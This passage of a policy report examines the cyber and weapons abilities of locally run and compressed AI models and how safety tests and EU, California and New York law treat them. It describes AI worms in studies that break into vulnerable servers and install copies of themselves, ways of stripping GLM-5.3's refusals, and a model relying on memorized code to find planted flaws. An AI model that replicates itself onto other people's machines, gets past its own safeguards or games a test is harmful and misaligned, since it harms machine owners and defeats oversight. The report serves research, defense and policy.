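You and colleagues gave a larger model, with 8 billion weights, the harder job of attacking a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. It completed 6 of 55 tasks, succeeding on the same two services in each of three runs and failing on all the others. A preliminary scan had already pointed to the answer for both services. The researchers did not test their control software without the model, and they acknowledge that the model may have contributed nothing. They also ran the model on the attacker's side, so the experiment doesn't show that it could operate unnoticed on a victim's computer.

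They argue that a success rate of one in ten could still be dangerous if attempts cost almost nothing. The model's failures were not independent, so this holds only for an attacker who tries thousands of different machines and needs only one with an obvious weakness. A conventional program that tries well-known weaknesses might do as well in these easy cases.

### What defenders can do

Hardware limits where a local model can run. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics cards. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-center processors over four years, most of them in product lines with enough memory to run their model. The hardware is therefore common, but the estimate doesn't cover how much of it an attacker could reach.

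Running a model also takes time and leaves traces. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model responses for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Older worms have spread much faster. A defender can look for large file transfers, unexpected use of graphics cards and repeated failed attempts, which You and colleagues' control software detected easily. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so a criminal version might be harder to spot. Companies that work with AI also move large model files and run models all day, so these signs are weaker evidence of an attack there. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to install, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion.

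Compression weakens some of these defenses. A smaller file takes less time to copy, and a smaller model puts less strain on the machine. On a laptop, Gemini Nano used about 3 GB of graphics memory and answered in 1.4 seconds, so an owner could easily miss the activity. Companies can opt out of Chrome's built-in model, but they lose the features that depend on it. Fleshman and Lucas suggest that browsers instead show when the model is in use, as they already do for the camera and microphone.

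Many useful precautions have nothing to do with the model. The Toronto worm relied on known flaws, reused passwords and badly configured machines, and it could reach any machine from any other. Faster updates and dividing the network into separate sections would have slowed it, whether its model ran locally or on a server.

Defenders can use local models too. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes using a specialized cybersecurity model to detect threats inside the browser, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their agent software to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A company can openly run a large model on its own servers, while an intruder on someone's laptop can only use a model small enough to run there unnoticed.

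## How much weapons and cyber ability do locally run models have?

The worms and other prototypes attacked machines with simple, planted flaws. Whether a locally run model could break into well-defended software, or help someone make a weapon, depends heavily on what counts as "local". The largest open models need a server with several data-center GPUs, which a user can own or rent. Models with up to about 150 billion weights fit on a single 80 GB GPU at 4 bits per weight. Laptops and phones usually hold models with one billion to a few tens of billions of weights. The most alarming results come from models that need a server and may not hold for smaller ones.

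### Cyberattacks with the largest open models

The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and released it only to selected defenders because of its ability to attack software.

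In one of their tests, ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent, the true gap could be anything from 6 points in Mythos Preview's favor to 3 points in GLM-5.3's.

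In a second test, the models had to take control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that there were 100 tasks, so the two models were two tasks apart. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved none.

These success rates are low, but until recently they were close to zero for almost every model. In earlier results that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choice. Only one other model did this at all, for two flaws, and it needed special software.

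Anthropic sells closed models, and Tom's Hardware speculates that hostility to open competitors may partly explain the analysis. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* reports that an outside tester, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks that it had examined, and about four months behind the best American systems. GLM-5.3 scored 40.4% on one set of tasks and 9.4% and 7.7% on two others.

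A four-month lag is consistent with Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out. Newer closed models are further ahead. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. These are much higher than the rates for complete exploits, probably because the score also credits partial progress. CAISI breaks the benchmark into a series of milestones. Another open model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on it.

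The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a broader task, carrying out attacks with many dependent steps in simulated networks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

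In July 2026, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

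The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones could be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

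Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. About 70 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run, but V4-Pro didn't get as far.

GLM-5.3's refusals offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also removed most of the refusals by altering the weights. IlSoftware.it reports that this took 2,200 hours of processor time and cost $4,400. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours. At the same hourly rate, that would cost about $1,200.

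### What it takes to run them

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion weights and uses 39 billion of them for each token. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models on servers, explains that the standard download stores the weights at 8 bits. That makes about 743 GB, which fits on a server with eight H200 cards of 141 GB each. The 16-bit version is twice as large and needs more than one server. (Tom's Hardware puts the 8-bit weights at 306 GB, which is close to the size of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash.)

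Another company, Inferact, has published a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 that takes up about 465 GB. It averages 5 bits per weight because Inferact left some parts of the model at 16 bits. The weights alone would fill more than two of NVIDIA's 180 GB cards, so this copy still needs a server. Quantization alone can't make GLM-5.3 small enough for a gaming computer. Even at 1 bit per weight, the model would take up 93 GB, too much for the 80 GB card that the Toronto worm's model used.

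Tom's Hardware argues that cost may be the biggest obstacle for malicious users. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens on a rented server would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. But this assumes the server produces a single stream of text at 100 tokens per second. A server can work on many requests at once, and it reads text much faster than it writes it, so the real cost could be far lower. A criminal group could probably afford a server more easily than a teenager with a gaming card, who probably couldn't afford one at all.

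The Flash model is a more worrying case for local use. It has about 321 billion weights and uses 18 billion of them per token, according to Featherless' *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Its architecture differs from GLM-5.3's, so it is a separate model and not a compressed copy. Fasano and colleagues gave it public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Because a person helped, the result doesn't show what Flash could do alone.

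Flash also comes at 8 bits, and NVIDIA lists only data-center cards as supported hardware. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* links to a version with part of the model at 4 bits. At 4 bits throughout, the weights would take about 160 GB, still too much for one 80 GB card. At 2 bits they would take about 80 GB and could in principle fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, as a slightly smaller DeepSeek model already does. The test of Flash at Zhipu's prices doesn't show whether a 2-bit copy could still write an exploit.

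### Models for one card or a laptop

Smaller models have carried out simpler attacks. The table lists the results for each kind of hardware, but the tests differ too much to compare the scores directly.

| Hardware | Model | Size of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | GLM-5.3, 743 billion | 743 GB at 8 bits | Complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts |
| Server | GLM-5.3-Flash, 321 billion | 321 GB at 8 bits | One exploit combining two known flaws, with human help |
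| One 80 GB card | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 54 GB at 16 bits | Broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of itself in 33% of runs |
| Laptop | The model that You and colleagues tested, 8 billion | About 5 GB at 4 bits | 6 of 55 tasks on a practice machine, perhaps thanks to a preliminary scan |

The Qwen model and the one behind the Toronto worm show that a model on one data-center card can attack poorly defended machines. This is serious because many real machines run outdated software. But using a simple, known weakness is much easier than writing an exploit for a modern browser. The evidence of cyber ability in models that run on laptops is even weaker, and the model built into Chrome helped only an intruder who had already broken in.

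If a 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-weight Qwen model kept most of the original's ability, a home user could carry out an attack that now requires a data-center card.

### The same model before and after compression

The clearest way to measure how compression affects a dangerous ability is to test the same model on the same task at full and reduced precision. The figures above compare GLM-5.3 with other models, so they don't measure that effect. They may also describe models that were already compressed. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 as officially released, which by default means 8-bit weights. AISI ran the open models it tested through outside hosting companies and doesn't report what precision those companies used.

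Results on ordinary tasks suggest that the 465 GB copy of GLM-5.3 would keep most of the model's skill, though it could lose more on long tasks such as writing exploits. But anyone who can run this copy has a server and could probably run the 8-bit version too. Fitting a model of this size on home hardware would require compressing it to 2 bits or fewer, and many models had already lost a great deal at 3 bits. Mild compression therefore does little to spread the most dangerous abilities beyond servers, though it probably preserves them.

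Directly testing whether compression weakens a model's ability to exploit software flaws would take many attempts, because success is rare. If the original model succeeds in 12% of attempts, 410 attempts with each version would reliably detect a drop only if the compressed copy's rate fell to about 6%. Detecting a drop to 10% would take nearly 4,000 attempts with each. Comparing the two versions on each flaw separately would reduce that number, since some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Testers would also have to remove refusals from both versions first.

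Memorization could also distort the comparison. Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model made some use of original code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed a flaw it had already found. Compression tends to damage rare memories early, so a compressed copy might score worse on a test like this because it had lost the original code, even if it were just as good at finding flaws in code that no model had seen. Testing on new or private code would avoid this problem.

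### Biological and other weapons

The best evidence about the biology ability of a model that fits on one graphics card comes from tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI tested its open models on practical laboratory problems while assessing how well they resisted tampering. Some of the problems depend on knowledge scientists usually gain through experience. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model at the time. The top models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1, which has almost six times as many weights, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

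This model's weights take up about 60 GB, and OpenAI published most of them at 4 bits. If OpenAI tested it in that form, a low-precision model on one card can nearly match the best closed models on this kind of question. The result doesn't show what compression removed, since OpenAI trained the model for low precision. It also dates from August 2025. Closed models had already far outperformed human experts on some questions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best ones exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%.

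Other tests are easier to run but provide less evidence of what a person could do with the answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Compression often degrades a model's written answers before its multiple-choice answers, so an unchanged WMDP score would be weak evidence that a useful ability had survived. A model with a low score might still help a user who has a textbook.

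Neither test involves a person trying to make anything. To measure how much a model helps with that, researchers compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked people with little training in the relevant science to write plans for a simulated attack. Some used a model from the start, some had only internet search, and others began with internet search and revised their plans with a model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

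Plans written with the model's help sometimes contained instructions that graders rated as equal to an expert's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over ordinary tools only for radiological weapons, so expert-level instructions didn't reliably lead to better plans. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND Corporation study that found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without models from the summer of 2023. All these studies graded plans on paper, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

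In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices did laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. (This is a different team from the one that tested the trustworthiness of compressed models.) The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models (four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (five people). With so few people finishing, the results are consistent with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 7-point advantage for the group with models. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it can't rule out a modest one.

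The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial may understate how much today's best hosted models could help a novice, but it may be a better guide to local models. On general tests, the best models that run on a gaming graphics card trail the leading ones by about 6 to 12 months, so by mid-2026 a home user could run a model roughly comparable to those the participants used. If the comparison holds for biology, a beginner with a local model would probably still have struggled in the laboratory. It may not hold, because small models tend to know fewer rare facts. The trial doesn't cover trained biologists, who could do the laboratory work themselves and might need help with only one difficult step.

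### Large models first, or small specialists

On one view, dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models and reach smaller ones later. Exploit writing has followed this pattern so far. Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model on ExploitBench in the spring of 2026, and an open model nearly matched it by the end of the summer. If the usual lag for gaming cards holds here, a home computer could run a model with similar skill between October 2026 and April 2027. Until then, defenders could find and fix the flaws that such a model would exploit.

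That forecast may well be too early. The usual lag is measured with tests of science questions and general ability, which a small model can pass more easily than it can carry out a long attack. AISI found that even the largest open models lag further behind on attacking whole networks than on narrow tasks. A model that runs on a home computer would also have to be newly trained or distilled, since quantization can't shrink GLM-5.3 enough to fit.

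On the other view, a small model could become dangerous in one field without a large general model reaching that level first. GLM-5.3 gives this some support. According to vLLM, it has the same architecture as GLM-5.2, and eWeek reports that its developer attributes its new cyber abilities to post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.2 solved none of the 100 program-takeover tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 4% of them, so better training raised the score without a larger model.

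A specialist model could also avoid using its limited space for history, poetry and foreign languages. Cyberattacks suit specialization because a program can often check whether an exploit works. Programs can also check answers in mathematics, where small models have already beaten GPT-4o.

But GLM-5.3 started from a very large model that could already program, plan and recover from mistakes, so its improvement doesn't show that the same training would work on a model with 8 billion weights. Irregular's scenarios required the model to choose a route, coordinate several machines and try something else when an approach failed. A small model specialized in hacking would need these general skills too. Flash is evidence that a somewhat smaller model can write a difficult exploit with some human help. It has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.3, but at 321 billion it is still a large model.

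Large models will probably keep gaining new cyberattack abilities first, with small models following after shorter delays as training improves. A small specialized model could still overtake them on a narrow task, such as finding one kind of flaw in one kind of program. In biology, a small language model is less likely to get ahead of large ones, because checking an answer can take days in a laboratory and much of the difficulty is in carrying out the work. However, a model trained on protein or gene sequences instead of text could be small and still useful to an expert, and a test of chatbots wouldn't measure its abilities.

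## How should safety tests and laws treat a compressed model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can expect other people to make compressed copies. The developer must decide which versions to test before release, and lawmakers must decide who is responsible for the versions the developer never sees. Both decisions depend on what compression does to a model.

If compression only widens access, the developer can test the original model with its refusals removed and use the result as an upper limit on what any quantized or pruned copy can do. It should also assume that the abilities testers find will spread. Quantizing a small model takes minutes, so if the 4-bit file fits on a gaming card, people who own one can have those abilities almost immediately. Abilities that need a server will probably take longer to reach home computers, which gives defenders some time.

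The reliability of the upper limit depends on the tests used to set it. Zhang notes that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer is unsure what a parent model can do, it will also be unsure what the compressed copies can do.

If compression can change a model's behavior or expose latent abilities, testers need to examine the version people will run as well as the original. They need to take particular care with models that have undergone unlearning, because rounding the weights to 4 bits can restore much of the knowledge that seemed to have been removed. A capable student model produced by distillation also needs its own tests, since it may do things that the model it started from could not.

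These policies are compatible, because they apply to different techniques and different kinds of test.

| Version released | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests for refusals and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized or pruned copy | Parent, with its refusals removed | The copy |
| Quantized copy of a model after unlearning | The model before unlearning, and the copy | The copy |
| Distilled student | The student | The student |
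| Model trained for low precision | The released weights | The released weights |

### Ferrara's case for testing the shipped version

Developers often test a model at full precision and assume the results hold for the compressed version. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that this leaves the model most people use largely unchecked. He tested several open-weight models, including the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, changing only the precision of their weights.

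The compressed models passed the usual short tests. They refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. Ferrara then asked open-ended questions that didn't call for any generalization about a group, such as how a landlord should deal with late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged. The models included stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers, according to a separate model used as a judge, and did so in all eight languages he tried.

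This is better evidence that short tests miss bias than that compression causes it. In Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), the research paper behind the article, the rate of stereotyped answers stays between about 24% and 27% across the levels of compression. Heavy compression therefore added at most about three per hundred compared with light compression, and the uncompressed models may also have given many of the others. Ferrara considers it uncertain whether bias rises with compression, because the result depends on which judge scores the answers.

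He makes three proposals:

- Developers should test quantized versions again for bias in open-ended answers.
- Every evaluation should record the precision and configuration of the model tested.
- Tests used for certification should include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

Recording the precision is the easiest proposal to carry out, and it is worthwhile even if compression does not increase bias. But a label such as "4-bit" may not be enough. Ferrara found that labels understated how far models had been compressed by a factor of three to 14.

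Ferrara doesn't expect better compression alone to solve the problem. Quantization methods use calibration text to preserve a model's abilities, but they don't optimize for fairness. He also warns against laws that require a particular remedy, because having the model reason before it answered roughly halved the effect in some model families and did nothing in others.

### The cost of testing every copy

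Nobody can test every compressed version of a model. The llama.cpp tool alone offers 23 formats for one Llama model, and other people can make dozens more versions with other methods and their own calibration text. The developer can't test most of these files before releasing the original model because they don't exist yet.

Developers can avoid much of the cost by not repeating the most expensive tests. A trial like the one in which 153 novices did laboratory work is far too expensive to run on each file, but the parent model's results already provide an upper limit for ordinary quantized and pruned copies. The tests worth repeating are those of refusals and bias, which are much cheaper. Asking all 23 Llama formats 1,000 questions each would produce 23,000 answers, which a program can collect and another model can judge.

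Developers could reduce the work further by testing only a few standard formats. A popular 4-bit format and the lowest precision in common use would be sensible choices, since 8-bit copies usually differ little from the original model. But the results wouldn't reliably apply to other formats or models, because a method that preserves one model's refusals can weaken another's.

Small tests can also miss an increase in unsafe answers. If a parent model gives unsafe answers to 7.4% of difficult questions, testers would need about 1,800 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% after compression. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would usually reduce that number.

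For compressed copies made by strangers, the developer could publish its test questions and the original model's results. A company that puts a downloaded copy into a product would then have to test only that file. Many hobbyists would never run the tests, so some people would still use unchecked models, and the main risk would be accidental harm.

### What developers test before an open release

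Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they will handle dangerous abilities. Zhang describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. The developer promises particular safeguards, which may include not releasing a model, if the model crosses a threshold in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Nearly all the frameworks have thresholds for those two areas. To cover compressed versions, a framework has to specify whether a quantized copy or a distilled student counts as the same model.

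OpenAI did worst-case testing on its gpt-oss models before releasing them openly in August 2025. It examined how well they resisted tampering and, according to Zhang, concluded that releasing them could add new biological risks. The released models had mostly 4-bit weights, which OpenAI could test directly.

DeepSeek reported separate mathematics, science and programming scores for each of the six models it distilled from R1. Testing each distilled model separately is the right approach, but these tests don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

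*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights. One company can therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had recently published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework, which did not require the company to publish one.

Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on research priorities that include deliberately retraining open models for harm before release, to test for worst-case misuse (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Retraining a model to comply should expose more harmful capability than rounding that removes a few refusals, so this test covers much of what compression could do by accident. The priorities also include checking that nobody can easily retrain a model to recover dangerous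 knowledge that its developer removed. That check should include quantization, which takes less compute than retraining.

### The European one-third test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, who develop the models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and companies the Commission considers covered. A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. If training took more than 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must test it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

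If a provider compresses its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model. Its guidelines mention distillation and quantization as reasons why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and conclude that a provider's later development of a model "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models." A provider must assess the risks of a model with systemic risk throughout that lifecycle, so this duty should extend to an official 4-bit version, though not necessarily with a full set of new tests for every file. It is less clear how the rule applies to a student that began as a separately trained model.

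Someone other than the original developer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary quantization uses far less, so a hobbyist who uploads a 4-bit copy takes on no duties as a provider.

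Distillation can also fall far below the limit, even when it changes a model a great deal. The guidelines estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training. A model with 32 billion weights trained on 18 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is about 1.2 × 10^24. Suppose someone then trains it on 800,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. Those 8 billion tokens add only about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Having a teacher the size of R1 write the solutions would add at most about 10^22 more, so the total is roughly a hundredth of the limit.

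DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight Qwen student, trained on the same number of examples, scored 15 points higher on a difficult science test than Alibaba's model of that size. That looks like a significant change in capability. The one-third test is only an indicator, so the European Commission could still treat the distiller as a provider. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

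Someone who does become a provider this way generally has to document only the modification. Providers of genuinely free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. For many small open models, the AI Act's documentation rules would therefore not require anyone to follow Ferrara's proposal and record the precision of the version tested.

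The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also exempts signatories from publishing safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A provider might seek this status for a quantized copy because it scores lower on tests of dangerous abilities, but lower scores don't show that the copy still refuses the requests the original model refused.

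### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes operations used for any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Before releasing a frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, the developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

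The law doesn't specify whether a 4-bit version counts as substantially modified. Each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides. Someone who only quantizes another company's frontier model doesn't have the duties of a frontier developer, because those apply to people who have themselves used, or plan to use, the amount of computation that defines a frontier model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, originally went further by also covering some models distilled from frontier models. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that distillation meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the act covered a distilled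 model only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

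| | EU guidelines | California and amended New York laws |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold for extra safety duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Developer's own compressed version | Generally the same model | New report if "substantially modified" |
| Compressed copy made by someone else | New provider if the change is significant, usually over a third of the original computation | No duties unless that person's own training passes the threshold |
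| Computation used to train a student's teacher | Not counted | No rule that adds it |

The old New York clause would probably have missed most distilled students anyway. Based on the guidelines' figures, an H100 processor running at half its peak speed would take about 860 hours to perform the 1.5 × 10^21 operations in the example above. Renting the processor for that long costs a few thousand dollars. The solutions would cost extra, but the total would still be far below the clause's $5 million threshold.

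### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, but a distilled student gets some of its ability from computation used to train its teacher. The 32-billion-weight model in the example used about a third of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's. A student can be below both limits even when its teacher is far above them. Under the EU guidelines, a student's total may have to include the computation used to write private training examples, but never the computation used to train the teacher.

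Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds cover the models in which dangerous abilities usually appear first. If a developer tests a large model and finds that it can write exploits, governments and software companies learn of the danger before small student models can write them too. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect measure of ability but considers it the best option for now.

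A high threshold also spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review is meant to keep the law focused on the frontier, so it is unlikely to extend the law to distilled models.

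The defense is persuasive as long as large models stay ahead and someone acts on the warning. It is weaker if a small specialized model gets ahead in one field, or if the teacher's developer never had to report on it. It is also weak when a person copies a closed model, because the provider's report describes a service with filters and monitoring that the student model lacks.

Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold and add a way to cover smaller models with dangerous abilities. In the EU, the Commission can already classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But developers below the threshold generally don't have to notify the Commission, so its staff or scientific advisers would have to notice such a model before the Commission could classify it. California and New York define frontier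 models by computation alone.
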